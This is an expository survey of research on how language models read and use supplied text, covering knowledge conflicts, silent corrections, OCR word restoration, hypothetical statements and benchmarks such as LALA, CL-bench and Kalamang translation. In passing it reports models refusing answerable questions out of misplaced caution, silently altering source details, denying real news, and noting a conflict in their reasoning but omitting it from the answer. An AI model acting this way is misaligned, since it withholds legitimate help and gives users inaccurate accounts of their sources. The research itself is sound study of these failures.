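Small models may ignore a passage even when it contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines 2,588 cases in which models with up to 7 billion parameters failed to answer correctly despite having such a passage. In most of them, the model's response had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The largest model declined to answer in 24% of its failures, which is misplaced caution rather than a misreading.

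*DocScope* (2026) separates the steps further. It gave four models the right pages of a long document, then the right regions of those pages, and finally the relevant facts already written out. Providing the right pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, by 11.6. Marking the regions added little. All four models gained most from the written-out facts, so their main difficulty was extracting the facts from the page once they had found it.

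*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) also reports a loss at this stage. Average accuracy was 75.4% when models received the key concepts for a problem and 62.9% when they had to extract them from relevant documents. In *DocScope*, models still made some errors when the facts were written out for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.0% of the questions correctly, and Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model, answered 78.6%. Failed search and misread characters cannot explain the remaining errors, so these errors are the best candidates for failures to draw the right conclusion.

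## Does what a model already knows distort what it reads?

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an error that comes from having too much knowledge. In its example, a teacher asks a chatbot to summarise a student's essay, which says that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This is accurate about Confucius, but it leads the teacher to believe that the student knows who he was.

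This is a knowledge conflict, and the summary is a misreading. But the model had the relevant fact, and it may have understood the student's sentence before replacing it.

### Silent corrections

To measure such corrections, Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names, places and other details with false ones. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 then summarised and rephrased the texts. The researchers counted a silent correction whenever the output contained the original detail but not the false one. The table shows the results for GPT-4o's summaries. The last column excludes details that a summary left out.

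| Altered details | Corrected | False version kept | Left out | Corrected, as a share of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the text | 5.4% | 10.7% | 83.3% | 32% |
| First quarter | 11.8% | 15.8% | 70.9% | 41% |
| Middle half | 2.4% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 31% |
| Last quarter | 1.0% | 3.7% | 95.3% | 21% |
| Central to the topic | 20.5% | 24.3% | 52.6% | 43% |

The overall rate is as low as 5.4% only because the summaries left out most details. When GPT-4o mentioned an altered detail, it restored the original about a third of the time. Summaries also draw heavily on the start of an article, which explains much of the difference between the first quarter and the last. When GPT-4o rephrased the whole text instead, its correction rate varied much less, from 18.0% in the first quarter to 13.7% in the last.

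These figures come from a method that swaps each detail for a single word with a related meaning, such as "Bohr" for "Einstein". A model may correct some swaps because replacing a longer name with one word can make the text look garbled. When a language model generated more natural substitutes, GPT-4o's summaries corrected only 2.1% of the details, or about 10% of those they mentioned.

Larger models generally made more corrections. With the single-word method, GPT-4o's correction rate was about twice that of GPT-4o-mini, and the Llama model with 8 billion parameters corrected 4.8% of the details, compared with 1.9% for the one with 1 billion. This makes sense, because a model can only correct a mistake if it knows the right answer. But size isn't the whole explanation, since the small reasoning model o4-mini had the highest rate, 7.7%. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly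 halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

When a text contradicts what a model already knows, the model often follows the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older studies. In the 2021 study, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models stuck to their stored answer 47% of the time. In the 2024 study, the passages were fluent texts that supported the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Tests that use clumsy alterations may therefore overstate how often a model would stick to its stored answer when reading a real document.

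### Typos that disappear in transcription

Stored knowledge can also change how a model reads single words. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues tested this at Amazon by altering some of the longer words in 1,706 documents, turning the pages into images and asking seven systems to transcribe them without adding anything. One version scrambled the letters inside a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Another used lookalike letters, and a third replaced the whole word with random letters.

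They scored the transcriptions with F1, which combines the share of transcribed words that are correct with the share of the document's words that the system captured. The table shows how much lower F1 was on altered research papers than on the unaltered versions. Qwen3-VL-235B is a general model that accepts images, and Tesseract is a traditional program for recognising printed characters.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL-235B, fall in F1 | Its errors that restored the original word | Tesseract, fall in F1 |
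|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 12.4 points | 80% | 0.2 points |
| Scrambled letters | 6.5 points | 69% | none |
| Random letters | 1.9 points | under 1% | 0.8 points |

About one word in eight was altered in these papers, so a fall of 12.4 points suggests that Qwen got most of the words with lookalike letters wrong. It copied random letters fairly well and mostly failed when the letters suggested a familiar word, so trouble recognising letters can't be the main reason. People also read through scrambled letters, often without noticing. Models specialised for transcription did better. GLM-OCR, for example, lost at most 1.6 points on the same papers.

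When transcribing a novel with invented names or a character who spells badly, such a model could change the text before any interpretation begins. Correcting an unusual spelling could remove a clue.

### Imaginary facts

A model may answer correctly about a familiar passage from memory. If the passage is altered and the model answers wrongly, it may have misread the text or relied on memory instead. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) avoids both problems by inventing the subject. "Bigos is a stew" agrees with what a model has learned about the Polish dish, and "Bigos is a cake" contradicts it. Zorg is invented, so "Zorg is a stew" neither agrees with nor contradicts what the model has learned.

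Researchers wrote 50 short passages of each kind and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all now long out of date. Every model scored almost perfectly on plain statements about imaginary subjects. On statements that contradicted what the models knew, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. When the contradicting statements were plain, 93% of the errors were refusals to answer. In the other 7%, the models answered from memory, for example by naming the euro when the passage said that Germany's currency was now the Deutsche Mark.

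The researchers then changed the passages so that they no longer answered the question. One passage said that if the Zogloxians had been part of a progressive society, they would have fought for women's rights. The model was asked what the Zogloxians fought for. It should have replied that the passage didn't say, but it answered "women's rights". Most models handled simple negation well, but all did much worse with "if", "might" and "could". Almost 95% of ChatGPT's errors on these imaginary passages came from treating a hypothetical or negated statement as a plain one.

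The models had no prior information about the Zogloxians, so missing or conflicting facts can't explain these errors. They look like failures of comprehension, although the question may have contributed by implying that the Zogloxians fought for something. A reader trying to be helpful might then offer the only candidate in the passage. But the models had instructions to reply "None" if the passage contained no answer.

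When the hypothetical statement in a passage happened to be true in the real world, models were more likely to report it as something the passage asserted. When the statement contradicted what they knew, most models did better than with imaginary facts, apparently because the contradiction led them to decline to answer. Declining was the correct response here, so they could get it right without noticing the "if".

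### When a familiar association beats the question

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example that needs no specialist knowledge. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there too. Short distances and walking go together so often in ordinary text that the association can outweigh the purpose of the trip.

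Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this inference misalignment. Their theory compares two routes from a question to an answer, a familiar shortcut and the route that the question requires:

P(shortcut answer) ÷ P(correct answer) ≳ (f_s ÷ f_c) × (a_s ÷ a_c)

Here f_s and f_c are the frequencies of the shortcut and the correct route in the training data, and a_s and a_c are the probabilities that each route produces its own answer. The sign ≳ means "at least about". If the shortcut is 20 times as common and both routes are equally reliable, the wrong answer should be at least about 20 times as likely as the right one.

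The formula depends on the assumption that a question's wording does not shift the balance between the two routes. That assumes much of what the theory is meant to explain, namely that the model overlooks the decisive detail. Hu and colleagues accept that strong evidence in a question can overcome a shortcut, and they can't observe the training frequencies of commercial models. Their experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem.

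The first experiment used 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists and a fact that ruled one of them out. For instance, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. The models also answered separate questions that tested whether they knew the deciding facts.

| Model and reasoning | Wrong, given only names | Wrong, given both scientists' profiles | Wrong, given only names, when it knew both facts |
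|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may make it look better than it is. The last column shows that the other models sometimes failed to combine two facts even when they knew each one separately. Missing facts still mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong on 37% of the questions where it missed at least one of the facts, about six times its rate when it got both right.

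The profiles nearly eliminated the errors, which shows that the models could understand and apply the decisive fact. They had trouble using stored facts in a comparison, which is closer to failed recall than to misreading. A simple preference for famous people does not explain the errors, since every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific association, such as one between a person and a prize, but they did not measure it.

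Their second experiment is better evidence about reading, because each of its 500 everyday questions contains the decisive detail. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The model wrongly said to walk. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The researchers designed the questions around tempting associations, so these rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

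### Literary questions with a misleading familiar answer

A model's associations with a famous text can also distort its reading. One question in LALA, a test of literary and linguistic analysis, quotes Othello calling Desdemona "Excellent wretch!" and asks how the speech shows his jealous suspicions. The premise is false, because Othello has no suspicions yet and "wretch" was a term of endearment. But Othello is famous for his jealousy, so an answer about jealousy comes easily. The models earned 29% of the available marks.

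For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) collected 236 open-ended questions, with ideal answers, from seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars. Seventeen models answered the questions. Six of the experts marked each answer 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers converted the marks into percentages, so a score of 50% can mean that every answer was half right.

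The researchers also had the models answer reworded versions of 222 questions. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B, marked those answers. The table compares the human marks on the original versions of the 222 questions with GPT-5.6 Sol's marks on the reworded ones.

| Model | Human marks | GPT-5.6 Sol's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% |
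| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 2.7% | 7.9% |

Foster and colleagues found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the words. In one question, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and full marks required both readings. DeepSeek R1 chose the second, while Gemini mentioned the second but dismissed it in favour of the first. Another question contained an argument that slipped from the past tense into the future. Thirteen of the 17 models got half marks, typically because they recognised the logical pattern but did not explain the change of tense.

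Every model scored zero on a question that presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. None adequately explained how the new style changed the meaning and turned the speech into a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. Sol also marked the models' 170 answers to reworded versions of the question, giving zero to 168 and half marks to the other two.

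Human markers gave every model, from a small Llama model to Claude Fable 5, zero on 11 questions in all. These zeros may reflect the marking as much as the models. On the Hamlet question, Qwen's average was 29%. On one of the others, Sol gave the answers to the reworded versions an average of 47%.

### How far to trust the LALA marks

Human markers and GPT-5.6 Sol put 132 of the 136 possible pairs of models in the same order. They agreed less about individual questions, where their marks for the same model differed by at least one point out of two in 21% of cases. Some of that difference may be because they marked different sets of answers.

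Qwen was a weaker judge. One question describes a man in a bright blue shirt who gives a friend a gardener's phone number from memory. When the friend asks where he got "this number", he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B explained the joke with a vinyl record and a song about a gardener, neither of which is in the story. Qwen gave this fabrication full marks, and Sol gave it zero.

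A low mark does not always mean that the model misread the text. On literary questions, Sol rated the answers at 84% for relevance but only 28% for covering the points in the ideal answer. Many answers lost marks for omitting something that another scholar might not consider essential, and roughly 50 of the ideal answers are only examples of what a good answer could say. Each answer received a single human mark, on a coarse three-step scale, from an expert who could see which model had written it. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that some questions need background knowledge, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge, misinterpretation or both.

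They argue from the overall pattern that training adds linguistic skills piecemeal rather than producing a general ability to interpret language. They point out that the two base models, trained only to predict text, could do almost none of the work, while related models with further training did far better. Among the open models, size had no clear relationship with scores. Average scores were also uneven across skills, at 45% on logic and 37% on questions about texts.

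This reading is plausible, but the results don't establish it. Base models answer questions of any kind poorly because they haven't been trained as assistants, and these two also had shorter output limits. A general ability would also produce uneven scores if some subjects had harder questions or stricter ideal answers.

LALA also provides newer evidence on hypothetical statements, which the models of 2023 handled poorly. Models averaged 52% on questions about modal logic, which deals with possibility and necessity, and 50% on those about conditionals, compared with 40% overall. The weakness Basmov and colleagues found may therefore have eased. However, LALA's questions mostly require models to explain an inference, which is different from noticing that "might" leaves a question unanswered.

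### News that a model rejects as false

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *WIRED* asked several chatbots about it, including the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that it attributed the confusion partly to sensational headlines and "social media misinformation". Claude and Gemini got the news right. The search service Perplexity got it wrong, and Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes it as saying Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

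*WIRED* said such answers were expected because that version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review questions whether the cutoff fully explains them, since chatbots can search the web. The cutoff explains why the model didn't know about the capture but not why it denied it, since a model with no information after September 2024 has no basis for saying what did or didn't happen in 2026. ChatGPT seems to have treated the event's absence from its weights as evidence that it hadn't happened.

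A model can prefer an outdated fact even when it has stored the current one and can produce it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined such cases in four open models and found that adding a date to the prompt corrected 61 to 81% of them. Putting the current fact in the context may not be enough either. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the best predictor that a passage would fail to change a model's answer was that the fact was disputed or liable to change over time, such as who holds an office.

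Models do not always deny events they could not have known about. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked five models from 2026 about 20 dated events of this kind, and every model answered "unknown" every time.

The same models could not reliably tell real news from invented news. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether an article was fabricated, the models said yes to the invented ones but also to nearly half of the genuine ones. Yet when an invented article appeared in the context of a forecasting question, it reversed 74 to 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. A model may therefore rely on a false report while doing another task, even if it would call the report false when asked directly.

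### When the user wants the model to resist

A teacher who asks for a summary of a student's work wants it to keep the student's mistake, but someone writing a health leaflet from a document with a wrong dose wants the model to object. In both cases the text contradicts what the model knows, and nothing in the text shows which response is right. So departing from a source is not always a defect, and a model that always followed its context would be easy to mislead.

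In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should at least disclose when a document conflicts with what it already knows. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that five models from 2026 could answer reliably, and generated documents supporting a wrong answer to each. On these documents and two older sets of conflicting passages, the models usually adopted the document's answer, except on one older set with more obvious falsehoods. Only about a third of their responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so a failure to understand the document can't explain those omissions.

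In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. So users are least likely to be warned about the errors that are hardest for them to notice. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. The models also occasionally objected to documents that supported the correct answer, so more warnings would probably mean more false alarms.

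A summary would suit both users if it said that the essay calls Confucius a US philosopher and added that he was Chinese. Li and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the given text. That instruction would help the teacher but might suppress the warning that the leaflet writer needs. Asking for a faithful summary and a separate list of apparent errors seems safer, though neither study tested that request.

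## Can a model learn something new from a text and use it?

Learning an unfamiliar game from its rulebook is harder than working out what happened in *The Salt Ledger*, because the reader must understand the rules and then play by them. An invented rulebook is also a good test for a chatbot, since the model has no stored knowledge of the rules and must learn them from the text.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built a large test of this kind called CL-bench. Experts wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some contexts contain the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, a new programming language, the rules of new games, or product manuals. Others contain measurements from which the model has to work out a law. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens, far less than a novel, so finding the right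 passage should be easier than in NoCha.

In one task, the model helps people operate delivery drones and has the manual for the drones' invented software. A user wants to send hazardous goods in gusty wind and asks for a command that skips the safety checks, but no such command exists. Gemini 3 Pro noticed this and refused to use it. However, its safe alternative left out the compulsory airspace request and didn't enter the drone's number or destination. The model failed the task because it met only two of the four requirements.

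Every task has a checklist like this, with 16.6 requirements on average, and a model solves the task only if it meets all of them. The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, came first with 23.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.8%. GPT-5.1 also marked the answers, but two other models agreed with its marks more than 90% of the time, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much.

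### What the score without the text proves

Dou and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks without their contexts. It solved 0.9% of them, almost 23 percentage points less than with the contexts, so nearly all of its successes depended on the supplied text. GPT-5.1 can sometimes learn rules it has never seen and apply them well enough to satisfy a long checklist.

The subtraction doesn't show why GPT-5.1 failed the other 76% of tasks when it had the text. The contexts contained everything new that the tasks required, so missing facts about the invented material can't be the reason. The model could have misunderstood the text, overlooked part of it, or understood it but made mistakes in carrying out the task.

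The 0.9% also doesn't show that all the subject matter was new. The contexts often contain the rules for what counts as a valid answer, so without them even a model that knew the subject perfectly would fail most of the checklists. Some contexts are entirely invented, but for others the experts altered real material or used specialised and very recent material, some of which a model may have learned in training.

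### Ignored or misapplied

The researchers sorted the failed answers by type of error, and did the same for *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test of 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, scattered notes and workout logs. An answer "ignores" the context if it leaves out a necessary fact or constraint. It "misapplies" the context if the model used the material but misinterpreted it or failed to put several pieces together. The table shows what share of each model's failed answers had each type of error.

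| Test and model | Ignored context | Misapplied context | Wrong format | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench, GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| CL-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 1.5% |
| CL-bench, DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 1.2% |
| CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 | 36.0% | 79.7% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| CL-bench Life, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9% | 76.0% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
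| CL-bench Life, DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.1% | 83.1% | 15.3% | 1.6% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because one answer can contain several errors. GPT-5.1 both ignored part of the context and misapplied another part in at least 17% of its failed answers.

On CL-bench, models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the context less often, but they misapplied it about as often as weaker models did. Misapplying the context is closer to a failure of comprehension than ignoring it is. A model that ignores a rule may not have detected it, or may have detected it but not acted on it.

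DeepSeek V3.2 took both tests, and its errors changed in the same way as those of the other two developers' models. So the difference in errors between the tests probably comes from the material rather than from newer models. Invented manuals and legal codes are full of rules that a model can leave out, while a group chat has fewer rules but is easy to misunderstand. In one CL-bench Life task, Alice, Brenda and Clara answer users' questions in a shared work channel. Alice created the channel and wrote its rules, but Clara makes the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro plainly misread the chat, taking Alice for the senior member of the team and Clara for her subordinate, and getting the rest of the reporting lines wrong too.

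GPT-5.4 had the highest score on CL-bench Life, 19.3%, but scored only 1.7% without the contexts. The length of the contexts doesn't explain the low scores, since GPT-5.4 did best on the longest ones.

### How much the marking matters

All-or-nothing marking makes a fairly competent model look poor. Suppose a task has n requirements, and a model meets each with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

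chance of solving the task = pⁿ

With p = 0.92 and n = 16.6, pⁿ is about 0.25, so a model that gets 92% of the details right could score 25%.

GPT-5.1's failures weren't quite that minor. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ran the model again with medium reasoning effort. It met 76.0% of the individual requirements and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent and every task had 16.6 requirements, it would have solved only about 1%. Some of the difference arises because a short checklist is easier to complete than a long one. The rest must arise because the errors were clustered in some answers, leaving others entirely right.

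Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near-misses, but their figures only partly support this. About one in five failed answers (281 of roughly 1,470) missed only one requirement, and the average failed answer missed about five requirements.

The pattern is similar in CL-bench Life, where most of GPT-5.4's answers were partly useful but few were completely right. Its score rose from 19% to about 77% when a task counted as solved if the answer met 60% of the requirements.

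The strict standard is fairer for some tasks than for others. An operator who flies a drone without the compulsory airspace request has broken the law, however good the rest of the plan is. In another task, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed because it didn't justify an assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position data. Those omissions are faults in a physics report, but they hardly suggest that the model misunderstood the data.

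The ten models did worst on tasks where they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%, about 6 points below the other categories. Strict marking can't explain this gap either, because these tasks had the shortest checklists, with 13.7 requirements on average, compared with 20.1 for tasks about following procedures. The models seem to have had trouble working out rules that the text did not state, although these contexts were also the longest.

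Dou and colleagues had no human scores for comparison. The experts who wrote the material already knew the answers, and other people might lack the background to follow it. A careful lawyer given the code of a fictional country might also miss one requirement in 16, so 23.7% doesn't measure how far models fall short of people.

### Poor comprehension or poor instruction-following?

Zhong and colleagues divided the requirements into content requirements, which concern what the answer says, and specifications, which are the context's own rules for the answer, such as which checks to make, what to leave out and what order to follow. In their example, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events. Noticing that an event number is missing meets a content requirement, while recording it with the exact warning label that the manual prescribes meets a specification.

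They classified 55.4% of the requirements as specifications, 22.6% as content, and the rest as ambiguous. They then checked whether the specifications could be derived from the supplied task and context. They could trace 95.5% to that material and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive from it. For most of the remainder, the excerpt they checked was too short to tell. The experts were therefore not marking models down for breaking rules the models hadn't been given. But the 95.5% applies only to the specifications, and a rule can be in the text without being important.

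Only 23.3% of the specifications could be guessed from the user's question. For the others, the model had to notice a rule in the context and realise that it applied. Zhong and colleagues see this as the main obstacle, and point out that specifications made up 75.3% of the requirements missed in the 281 near-misses.

Their own results suggest a broader problem. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on content requirements (73.4% met) than on specifications (76.7%). Specifications account for most of its errors largely because there are so many of them. Some also require more than obedience. The largest group of specifications, at 42.9%, covers checks and unusual cases, where a model often has to understand the situation to see that a rule applies. Only 3.0% require an exact phrase, and 1.2% concern tone or role.

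Zhong and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model lists the rules its answer must satisfy, writes a draft, checks it against the list and repairs it. The model has no access to the official checklist. This method raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%. Listing the rules before answering, without the check and repair, raised it to 26.1%. A list from a different task lowered the score to 19.8%, so the benefit came from the rules themselves and not just from extra computation. The best of twelve existing methods, several of which search or reorganise the context, raised the score by less than 1 point.

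Other researchers got similar gains without adding any information. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), GPT-4.1's score rose from 11.1% to 16.5% when the model was given a written set of skills drawn from the context. In *ContextGuard* (2026), a structured self-check raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 10.4% to 15.8%. In all these cases the model did better with the same text, so some of its earlier failures didn't reflect the limit of what it could understand.

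Most of the failures remained, however. According to Zhong and colleagues, 83% of the requirements that GPT-5.1 still missed were at least partly covered by its own list. Their pass rates imply that the list fully covered about 37% of the missed requirements and partly covered about 46%. The model may have only half understood a partly covered rule, so these misses were not necessarily all failures to follow rules it understood. Poor instruction-following clearly causes some of the failures on CL-bench, and strict marking multiplies their effect, but neither accounts for all of them.

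### Newer models

Epoch AI, a research institute, charts results from CL-bench's public leaderboard using the same all-or-nothing measure. Small differences between scores mean little. Different researchers got different scores for GPT-5.1 (23.7%, 22.6% and 21.1%), partly because they used different settings. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* lists the newer MiniMax M3 at 20.5%.

A similar test suggests that the best models have since improved. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) measures how well models follow instructions in long contexts while working as agents, again with strict marking. When it came out in June 2026, no model scored above 25%, and GPT-5.5 scored 21.5%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 36.2%, and Anthropic has since released a newer version of it. The CL-bench scores from late 2025 are therefore probably well below what current models can do.

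### Translating a language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no presence on the web. Researchers have used a 500-page grammar of it by the linguist Eline Visser to test whether a model can learn a language by reading about it. They score translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference version.

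According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), the first such system scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book, later scored 59.1, which the paper describes as better than a human. That person had studied the same materials and was not a Kalamang speaker. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) interpret the same results as worse than that person's.

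A grammar book explains a language's rules and gives translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two to find out which the models were using. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2024, and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below use chrF++, a version of the measure that also counts matching words, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

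| Material supplied | English into Kalamang | Kalamang into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but provided most of the benefit. Adding the explanations made no real difference to translation into English. It improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but by only 0.7 when the researchers laid the examples out more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence.

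Even that small gain may have come from vocabulary. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared in the supplied material. The explanations quote Kalamang words, which may be why they helped at all on their own, though they helped less than a plain word list.

The explanations could also make translations worse. Gemini already knew some Guarani, a language of Paraguay, and scored 26.6 when translating into it without help. A whole Guarani grammar lowered the score to 22.2, and the explanations alone lowered it to 19.3.

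These results don't show that models can't understand grammar. Visser wrote the book for linguists rather than learners, and rules about word order don't provide vocabulary, such as the Kalamang word for "dog". When models had to identify which of two Kalamang sentences had its words in the wrong order, adding a compact list of the language's grammatical features to the examples improved accuracy by up to 3 percentage points.

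Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a small model they trained to translate from reference material. They also trained and tested versions that each lacked one kind of material. On translation into Kalamang, the version without grammar passages scored 1.5 points lower than the full version, the one without example sentences 7.3 points lower, and the one without a dictionary 8.4 points lower. The replication is inexact because the model received only two short grammar passages per sentence. A program picked these passages for the text they shared with the prompt, so they may often have been about the wrong rule.

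### Rules without examples

Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages and gave the model no examples, only the rules linking them, including the vocabulary. They illustrate the method with real languages. One rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. Others match "I" with *watashi wa*, "the box" with *hako wo* and "open" with *akemasu*. Applying the rules to "I open the box" gives *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. Each sentence has one correct translation, so the researchers could require an exact match. They found that overlap scores like chrF made the translations look considerably better than they were.

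GPT-5 was almost perfect on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. It handled different word orders equally well, so it was not just copying the order of the original. This is good evidence that a model can learn a rule from a statement of it, without examples. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules a human language needs, and it also fell on sentences of more than 20 words. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated, and inventing a word. The invented words were fabrications, made even though the model had the right words in its context.

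This finding is compatible with Aycock's, although Petty and colleagues present it as evidence against Aycock's conclusion. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a formal rule is easier to apply than a page of linguistic description. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) uses material closer to a real grammar book. The study created new languages by encrypting Latin and French, supplied realistic grammars for them, and tracked what each example revealed. Šnajdr and colleagues summarise the result as a measurable ability to learn from the explanations, which was limited for complex grammar.

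Šnajdr and colleagues also showed that training can improve how a model uses a text. They gave Qwen3-4B dictionaries, examples and grammar passages for other languages and rewarded it for good translations. Its average score on Kalamang and four other languages absent from this training rose from 18 to 27. Without the supplied material, the trained model scored about 12 on these five languages, no better than before training, so it had not learned the languages themselves. When the researchers instead trained the model to reproduce reference translations, it did better on the languages it had practised, but its average on the five others fell to 9, even with the material supplied.

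## How do evaluators tell the two failures apart?

To find the cause of an error, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time and check how it affects the answer. The seven steps below do this for the question of who burned the family's account book in the invented novel *The Salt Ledger*.

The answer is Ines, although she blames her brother Tomas. Suppose the harbour log in chapter 19 reads "T. over the bar at dusk, in on the morning flood". To see that this clears Tomas, a reader must know that the bar is the sandbank at a harbour mouth, so he went out to sea at dusk. A reader who takes the bar for a pub will think he spent the evening ashore.

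### Is the text new to the model?

Evaluators first need to confirm that the model has not seen the text. The best evidence is the text's history, for example that it never left the author's computer or was published well after the model's training cutoff. But a text that is new to one generation of models may not be new to the next. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used news from March to November 2025, which most of the models it tested could not have seen. The latest models have later cutoffs, so the same news no longer works as unseen material for them.

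In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used obscure subjects and questions that need several steps to test how well models search the web. They did not rely on unseen material because training cutoffs differ too much between models.

If the history is uncertain, an evaluator can check how familiar the subject is to the model. Lee, Hsu and Chen (2024), in *LLM Hallucination Reasoning with Zero-shot Knowledge Test*, did this by adding random noise to a model's internal representation of a name. If a model knows that pikas live in rocky areas, garbling "pika" makes it less likely to predict "rocky". If the animal is a made-up "Snakadsau", there is no knowledge to disrupt, so the predictions hardly change. The score is:

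knowledge score = average of KL(P ‖ P̂) over the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in the answer

P is the model's probabilities for the next token, P̂ is those probabilities after the noise is added, and KL measures how much they differ. A low score suggests that the model made up the answer because it lacked the knowledge.

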